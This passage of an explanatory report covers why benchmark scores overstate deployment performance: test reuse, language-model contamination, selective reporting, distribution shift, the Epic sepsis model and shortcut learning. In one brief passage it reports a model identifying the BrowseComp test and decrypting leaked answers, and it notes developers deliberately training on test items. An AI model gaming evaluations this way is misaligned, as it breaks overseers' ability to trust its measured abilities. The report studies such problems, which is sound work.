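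This was puzzling because the old images had an agreement rate of 71%, which should have made them at least as hard as the new ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a likely explanation. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its agreement rate depended partly on chance. If eight of ten workers accept a photograph from an unfiltered Flickr pool, where many pictures are unclear, there is a good chance that most other groups would accept it less often. This is less likely for an ImageNet photograph with the same result, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered for clarity. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the agreement rate was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

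Most of the drop therefore came from a slight difference in the distribution of the new images, which concerns premise 2 rather than premise 1. But the experiment could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's original score by about the same number of points, as Recht and colleagues acknowledged. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from the same images as the first.

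### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle divides each competition's test set at random into a public part, which determines the ranking that contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each.

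They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. In the largest competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 entries, the gap was about one point at most among the top tenth of entries, which contestants had presumably tuned the most. In newer data from *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), public and private scores also generally rise together, though with considerable variance.

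Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. In one, the public and private cases were not split randomly. The other four had very small test sets. One of these had 90 public cases, and another had roughly 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

Medical test sets are often far smaller than that. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* mentions a schizophrenia competition with 120 test cases. Hoeffding's margin for that many cases is 12.4 points for a single model, and larger for the best of several. In another competition, to diagnose autism from brain images, the analysts did overfit the public data. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle therefore apply least to the tests a hospital manager is likely to read about.

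### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt offered one explanation in *The Ladder* (2015), which proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. Researchers tend to behave as if they had such a leaderboard, because they build on improvements and forget the rest. The contestant with 1,000 sets of random guesses would learn almost nothing from it, because very few of the sets would score high enough to be reported. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

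Another explanation is that competing models make similar errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When models make the same mistakes, testing a second one adds little to the risk of a misleading score. If the models are fixed in advance, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 of them to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images with a margin of error of one percentage point. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

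Having many possible answers may also limit overfitting to a reused test set. With 1,000 classes of object, learning that a guess was wrong rules out only one answer, but on a yes-or-no question it reveals the correct one. A yes-or-no test for pneumonia therefore lacks this protection. Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations apply at once.

### How test questions leak into training data

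Training a model on the test set, which researchers call contamination, exposes it to all the answers. Reusing a test set reveals far less, because a contestant sees only scores, and each score carries very little information about the 10,000 answers. Contamination was easy to prevent when a model's training data was one labelled collection of images, but language models train on much of the internet, where most benchmarks are public, and even their developers cannot read all the training data.

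*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test material can get into a model's training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files along with other web pages, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. The question-and-answer data they use for later stages of training may contain similar items. They may also include the test questions deliberately to get a higher score.

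A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online. The test's answers had leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, the model identified the test and decrypted the answers.

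### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to check for leaked test questions is to search the training data for them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for text that was identical, nearly identical or similar in meaning. Simple text matching misses paraphrases and translations, and any such search requires access to the training data.

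Outsiders have to examine the model's behaviour instead. They can check whether it assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the wording of the test questions, or whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in the benchmark's order than in a random order. They can also give it half a question and see if it produces the rest. High probabilities do not prove that a model memorised the text, however, since some sentences are predictable.

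OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested three models for leaked data from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. Another model questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, and a separate model checked that the questioner had not given the answer away. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

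OpenAI also found a case where such knowledge helped. One task's hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### How much contamination raises scores

Finding a test question in the training data does not show how much the leak raised the score. The model might have answered correctly anyway, or might not have remembered the answer. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four choices, and the correct one depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each of two language models, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks.

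The models scored about 25% on tasks whose facts they had not seen, no better than guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose facts they had seen. The advantage was almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the structure of the data or code. Removing exact copies of test questions from training data would therefore not remove the whole effect. Testers cannot use these numbers to correct scores on other benchmarks, because the effect varied threefold even within the experiment and because models can answer most real questions, unlike these, without having seen them before.

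*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four publicly available base models, which are language models before the later training that makes them useful as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, complete with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and one of its copies preserved a spelling mistake in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong:

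| Base model | Original average | With leaked items marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The 16.6 points probably overstate what it gained from the leaks the researchers found, because it could have solved some of those questions without them. Its adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% is implausibly low for a model that does well elsewhere. However, the method misses questions that a model remembers but does not write out. The table is strong evidence that the original ranking is unreliable, but it does not establish the correct one. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also found signs of contamination in many models, but to very different degrees, so two similar scores may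 deserve different levels of trust.

### Training on the test task

Even without using any test questions, developers can raise a score by training on material that closely resembles them. Hardt warned about this unequal preparation in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test of this using 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. An earlier team had altered the requirements or the starting code of each task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points suggest that the models had adapted to the familiar versions, but the altered tasks may also have been harder, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

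The results of a second experiment in the same paper are harder to attribute to task difficulty. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests checked that each voice stayed within a certain range. The task description mentioned no ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four correctly when the researchers asked it for its instructions. While solving 63 tasks, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one.

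Preparing a model for a test does not by itself violate premise 1. If a model was trained on thousands of X-rays similar to the benchmark's but was never exposed to the test images, its score is still a fair estimate of how well it will do on more images of that kind. The score becomes misleading when people take it as evidence of wider ability, or use it to compare a prepared model with an unprepared one.

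### Selective reporting

A leaderboard can mislead even if its questions are secret and every score is reported correctly. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 questions and publishes only the best result. If every version has a true accuracy of 80% and their scores vary independently, the best will score about 82.4% on average. Similar versions tend to get the same questions right or wrong, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but readers cannot correct for it without knowing how many versions the company tried.

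*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of questions. It would also need to list every version a company had submitted, to expose selective reporting.

### Remedies and their limits

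Keeping the test questions private is the simplest remedy, and OpenAI recommends it despite the cost of having experts write and grade new tasks. Outsiders then have to trust the owner of the test, because they cannot check the questions for errors. Developers can still learn a little about the answers from each published score, so privacy does not prevent adaptive overfitting. If testers send the questions to a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer may also be able to store them.

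New questions avoid this problem for a while, since a model cannot have trained on a question that did not exist yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and never added to the public software projects involved. Yet the two models lost 13 to 16 points on DeepSWE when the tasks changed. Replacing questions regularly also makes scores difficult to compare over time, because a new batch may be harder or easier. Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that keep adding cases that current models get wrong, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on these can stall after a few rounds.

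To address unequal preparation, Hardt recommends fine-tuning, or giving every model the same additional training on the test task before comparing them. Testers can do this only if they have access to the model's weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning does not remove test answers that a model has already memorised. The comparison also shows how well a model performs after the extra training, which may not be what a hospital needs to know if it plans to use the model as sold.

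### How much of the gap premise 1 explains

For image classifiers with large test sets, failures of premise 1 explain very little of the gap between benchmark and deployment. In the Kaggle competitions, test set reuse typically accounted for a point or less, while a small change in how people selected photographs lowered ImageNet models' scores by several times as much. For tests with a few hundred patients, luck and selection together could account for ten points or more. For language models on public benchmarks, the problem ranges from about one point to more than ten, and readers usually cannot tell from the score which models it affects.

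A hospital can largely avoid reused or leaked test data by testing a model on its own recent X-rays, which have never been public. But if the model scores lower on them than on the benchmark, the hospital will not know whether the benchmark score was inflated or whether its patients and scanners differ from those in the benchmark.

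## Distribution shift between benchmark and deployment

Predicting deployment performance from a benchmark score also assumes that the hospital's cases have nearly the same distribution as the benchmark's (Premise 2). Researchers call any difference between the two a distribution shift. Some shift is almost certain, because most benchmarks use cases from a few hospitals and most buyers are other hospitals. The manager needs to know how much the shift changes the model's performance, and whether the hospital can find this out before relying on the model.

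### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability that a case has input x, such as a certain X-ray, and correct answer y, such as pneumonia. This probability can be split into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each kind of image appears, and P(y | x) is the chance that a patient with that image has pneumonia. P(y) is the share of patients who have pneumonia, and P(x | y) describes what the X-rays of patients with and without it look like.

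In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a hospital may X-ray most patients in bed with portable machines, while most of the benchmark's images come from fixed ones. If the benchmark contains enough images of both kinds, testers can correct for the difference by weighting each benchmark image by its P(x) in the hospital divided by its P(x) in the benchmark. The earlier calculation of a 21% error rate on a ward with many portable machines used this correction. Reweighting cannot correct for the difference if the benchmark has no images from portable machines.

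In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Pneumonia is more common in January than in July, but a pneumonia patient's X-ray looks much the same in both months.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, one hospital may record sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, when a billing code for it appears. Another may record it when test results and treatment meet a clinical definition. Patients with identical vital signs at the two hospitals can then have different correct answers. Reweighting cannot fix this, because some of the benchmark's answers are wrong by the new hospital's standard.

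A move to a new hospital usually involves a mixture of all three.

### What prevalence does to a positive result

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and label shift changes only the prevalence, which is the share of patients who are ill. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Share of positive results that are right |
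|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The last column is the precision, which medical papers call the positive predictive value. With prevalence p, it is

precision = (sensitivity · p) / (sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p))

At 2% prevalence there are 49 healthy patients for every sick one, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives. With the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.8% for 90% of positive results to be correct again.

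The test classifies 90% of patients correctly in every row of the table, and its sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change either, so a paper that reports only those figures would not reveal the change in precision. Benchmark makers often collect extra cases of a disease to have enough to learn from, which makes precision higher on the benchmark than it will be in a clinic.

A hospital that knows its own prevalence can calculate the new precision with the formula. But this assumes that sick patients look the same in both places. Patients at a screening clinic have earlier and milder disease than those on a hospital ward, so the sensitivity would probably fall as well.

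### A bound on the error in a new setting

Theorists have worked out what a model's error in one setting implies about its error in another. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the benchmark's distribution and T the hospital's. For every model f in a class H of yes-or-no rules,

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

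R_S(f) is the model's error rate on the benchmark's distribution, which a good test set estimates.

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the rate at which two models in H disagree can differ between the benchmark and the hospital. Half of d(S, T) is the largest such difference for any pair of models. If some pair disagrees on 4% of the benchmark's X-rays and 14% of the hospital's, and no pair has a larger difference, then ½ · d(S, T) is 0.10.

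The remaining term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model in H can achieve on the two distributions together:

λ = min over h of [R_S(h) + R_T(h)]

If the benchmark error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 3%, the model's error in the hospital is at most 18%.

The proof compares f with the model h* that achieves the minimum in λ. In the hospital, f's error is at most h*'s error plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. That share exceeds the corresponding share on the benchmark by at most ½ · d(S, T). On the benchmark, f and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most R_S(f) + R_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, since h*'s errors on the benchmark and in the hospital sum to λ.

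A hospital can estimate the distance without any diagnoses, because the estimate depends only on where models disagree. For a simpler version of the distance, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish the hospital's X-rays from the benchmark's. If the classifier can hardly do so, the distance is small. With large neural networks, though, the distance term is often useless, because a very flexible class may contain two models that agree on nearly every benchmark image and disagree on nearly every hospital image. The bound then exceeds 100%.

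λ is a different matter, because R_T(h) is an error rate in the hospital, and nobody can calculate an error rate without correct answers. Suppose the hospital's X-rays are indistinguishable from the benchmark's, but its doctors use a stricter definition of the disease and give a different answer in 30% of cases. The distance is zero. A model that is perfect on the benchmark is nevertheless wrong about 30% of the hospital's patients. λ is at least 30% too, since no model can match both answers where they differ, but comparing the images would never reveal this.

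If doctors labelled some of the hospital's own cases to estimate λ, the hospital could use the same labels to measure the model's error rate directly and would hardly need the bound. With 500 labelled cases, the Hoeffding margin on that error rate would be 6.1 percentage points.

### Accuracy on the line

The bound allows almost any result after a shift, but experiments have found a much more regular pattern. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, models lost accuracy but still ranked in nearly the same order. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on cases from its training distribution and on shifted cases. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

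In most of the comparisons the models lay very close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Number of models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | same classes, photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
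| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating benchmark scores to scores on shifted cases, but rarely off it. So a model with a higher benchmark score usually scored higher on the shifted cases too, though often far below its benchmark score.

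Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from results like these that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, because only the rankings, not the accuracy figures, carry over to other datasets.

The most striking support comes from *ImageNot*, in which Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible, using noisy web data. They then took the main network designs that had successively improved on ImageNet and trained each from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who count six designs, add that the gains from one to the next were also similar.

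For ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network on the new data, so their results are evidence about network designs rather than particular trained models. A hospital usually buys a model already trained on patients from elsewhere. Miller and colleagues came closer to that situation by testing trained models on new data without retraining them.

If rankings do carry over to the hospital, the manager can use a benchmark to choose among several products. But the best of them may still be too inaccurate to use, and the manager cannot tell this from the ranking. Working out how benchmark scores relate to accuracy at the hospital would require testing several models on its own labelled cases.

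The clearest exception in the experiments is also medical. In Camelyon17, models detect tumour cells in tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph the tissue. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

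### Shifts that the benchmarks leave out

Olawale Salaudeen, the lead researcher on ImageNot, has also led the main criticism of accuracy on the line. It concerns spurious correlations, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow. If the shifted photographs also show most cows on grass, the classifier will do well on them too, since relying on grass raises its accuracy on both sets of photographs. Only photographs without that correlation, such as cows on sand, would reveal the problem.

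*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations. It proves that under these conditions accuracy on the line disappears, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original data no longer tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading shift benchmarks it examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they do not contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test for. The paper recommends looking for data from events that disrupted the usual correlations, such as a pandemic.

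This is a strong objection to treating the line as proof that models are robust, but it does not establish how often harmful shifts occur in practice. If most hospitals differ from the benchmark in ways that leave the spurious features predictive, existing benchmarks are a reasonable guide to what most buyers will experience. Datasets that researchers chose for convenience cannot show whether this is the case.

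### Reversals hidden in the average

A second objection is that a benchmark may contain harmful shifts and still show a strong correlation between original and shifted accuracy, because averaging hides them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections and the shifted test images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original and the shifted data was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the test images in which the correlation was as negative as possible. It found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

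A model can do worse on three quarters of the images and still do better overall. Suppose that model A has a higher benchmark score than model B, and that 77% of the hospital's patients are in the large group. In that group, A is correct for 70% of patients and B for 72%. In the small group, A is correct for 90% and B for 50%. Overall, A is correct for about 75% of patients and B for about 67%. The manager would choose A, although it is less accurate than B in the large group.

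An algorithm that searches for a reversal might find one by luck, so the researchers ran several checks. The correlation remained negative on models that had not been used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficult images alone do not explain the reversal. The reversal weakened but did not vanish when the search and the check used different families of networks. In this dataset, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest.

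These checks used new models but the same images, so they don't show whether the reversal would recur in new X-rays. A correlation of −0.60 can also occur when differences in accuracy are very small. The size of the subset varied greatly. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal made up only 6% of the test images.

The researchers found no reversal for vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and were not trained specifically for these tasks. Their correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because the models may have seen the public X-rays in training, or both sets of images may have been equally new to them.

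Models that perform better on data like their training data sometimes perform worse on data from a different distribution, even without any selection of images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports this inverse relation on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In such cases, the model with the highest benchmark score can be a worse choice for deployment than a lower-scoring one.

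Errors in the training labels are one possible reason that models with higher benchmark accuracy do worse after a distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images after linking the region to the correct label and adding wrong labels at a rate of 0.5. Among models trained until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on the original distribution tended to have lower accuracy after the shift. The relation was positive when the labels were clean or training stopped earlier. In a simpler simulation, more training data lowered accuracy after the shift if some labels were wrong. Many medical labels contain errors, including those that software extracted from reports to train CheXNet, though probably at a much lower rate than in this experiment.

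### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

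Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on their own patients. This is external validation, or testing a finished model on data from a site or period not used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the AUC was 0.63. Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and reports an AUC of 0.65.

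A different rate of sepsis cannot explain the fall by itself, because AUC does not depend on prevalence. Part of the explanation is concept shift. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used a clinical definition it considered more meaningful to patients. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects differences in both the definition of sepsis and the patients, and the published results do not separate the two effects.

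Epic released a second version in 2022. It no longer has the first version's problem of using antibiotic orders, which often mean that a doctor already suspects an infection, to predict sepsis. It also allows each hospital to tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using data from the period just after each had switched to it. To compare the systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

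| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. Here too, AUCs varied between hospitals, but the second version did better at every one.

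The table shows label shift in practice. MetroHealth has the best AUC and specificity but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of its alerts would be correct instead of a fifth. The thresholds also matter. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases there.

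The model did better at hospitals where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. The share was 72% at Emory and 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that begins later, in patients who are already ill with something else, is harder to predict. So even under one definition of sepsis, the mix of cases differs between hospitals.

These results are considerably better than those of 2021, but they do not show that a model can move to a new hospital unchanged. All four systems had tuned the new version on their own patients, and Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test it without tuning. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means detecting about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

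### External validation in radiology

The sepsis model might be an unusually bad example, but many other medical models also do worse on new data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms with both internal and external test results. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21.

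Some loss is therefore normal, but about half the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing at all. These losses are generally milder than the one seen with Epic's first version, but they may understate the problem, because researchers whose algorithm fails at another hospital have less reason to publish the result. External validation was also rare. Of the 516 studies of medical image analysis that Kim, Jang and colleagues reviewed in 2019, only 31 (6%) included it.

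### Skin disease in public datasets and in a hospital

Language models that accept images raise the same problem in a new form, since one general model may be tested on any benchmark and used in any clinic. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on three public collections of skin photographs and on 5,811 cases from Yale's hospital dermatology service from 2014 to 2023. Each model had to name three possible diagnoses and scored a point if the correct one was among them. Another language model marked the answers, and dermatologists checked a sample of its decisions.

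OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the best of the five, and Google's MedGemma-4B was the best of the four with public weights:

| Test cases | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DermNet (public) | 42.3% | 26.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (public) | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| SCIN (public) | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| Hospital, photographs only | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Hospital, with the referring doctor's notes | 38.9% | 28.8% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 42% on DermNet to 25% on the hospital's photographs. The size of the drop depends on which benchmark is used for comparison, and is 24 points from SCIN but only 8 from Fitzpatrick17k. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and has since released much stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems' accuracy.

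Severe cases made up 44% of the hospital's cases, compared with about 19% in the public collections. This difference explains at most part of the fall in accuracy. Even if GPT-4.1 had got every severe case in DermNet wrong, raising their share to 44% would have lowered its accuracy only to about 29%. The rest of the fall must come from other differences, such as which diseases occurred within each group, or the uneven lighting, framing and backgrounds of the hospital photographs. Members of the dermatology team took some of these photographs, which may have made them better than usual, so referrals from a family doctor could be harder.

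The 25% figure also comes from an artificial situation, because dermatologists receive a note with the photographs. With the notes, GPT-4.1 recovered most of what it had lost. Some of that recovery came from the referring doctors, since GPT-4.1 reached 47% when a note suggested a diagnosis and 32% when it did not. Notes could also mislead the model. It got about a third of the cases it had diagnosed correctly from photographs alone wrong after reading a note that suggested no diagnosis.

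The notes also changed the order of the weaker models. In cases whose notes suggested no diagnosis, the general-purpose model InternVL was right 7.4% of the time from photographs alone, and the medical model LLaVA-Med 3.7%. With the notes, InternVL was right 11.6% of the time and LLaVA-Med 19.0%. A hospital that supplies notes would have picked the worse of the two if it had relied on a ranking from photographs alone.

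## Shortcuts and underspecification

Two X-ray models can reach the same benchmark score by using different features of the images. A hospital manager who treats them as interchangeable is assuming that models with equal scores behave alike in deployment (Premise 3). That assumption fails when some of those features correlate with disease in the benchmark data but not in the manager's hospital.

### A true sign and a scanner mark

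A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the benchmark data but not in general. Suppose a cloudy patch on the lung, a true sign of pneumonia, matches the diagnosis in 85% of cases at hospitals A and B. Hospital A sends most of its sickest patients to a scanner that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image, so the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases there. Hospital B assigns patients to scanners by coin flip, so the mark matches the diagnosis in only 50% of its cases.

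| Feature the model uses | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | 85% | 85% |
| Scanner mark | 95% | 50% |

Switching from the sign to the mark gains 10 points on a benchmark made from A's X-rays and loses 35 points at B.

A model could use both features, but this would not improve its accuracy at A. If errors in the sign and the mark are independent, the two disagree in 18.5% of A's cases, and the mark is right in 77% of those. A model trained to minimize errors at A will therefore always follow the mark and ignore the sign. More test cases from A would not reveal the problem, because they would only confirm the 95% accuracy.

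### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to this example in real data. They rebuilt CheXNet, trained it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana as the external test. Together, the three sources supplied 158,323 X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

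The model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Yet its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC is based on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and in nearly three quarters of these pairs the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

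A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each source. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied how it was divided:

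| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the internal AUC rose by 0.16 and the external AUC, measured in Indiana, fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and each AUC measured there could be off by about 0.09. Models trained on a single source did about as well in Indiana as on images from their own source, so shortcuts did not always ruin performance on images from a new source.

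### COVID-19 models that read the labels

In 2020, many researchers announced models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They had few images of the new disease, so they often took all positive cases from one collection and all negative cases from another. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", because any difference between the two collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

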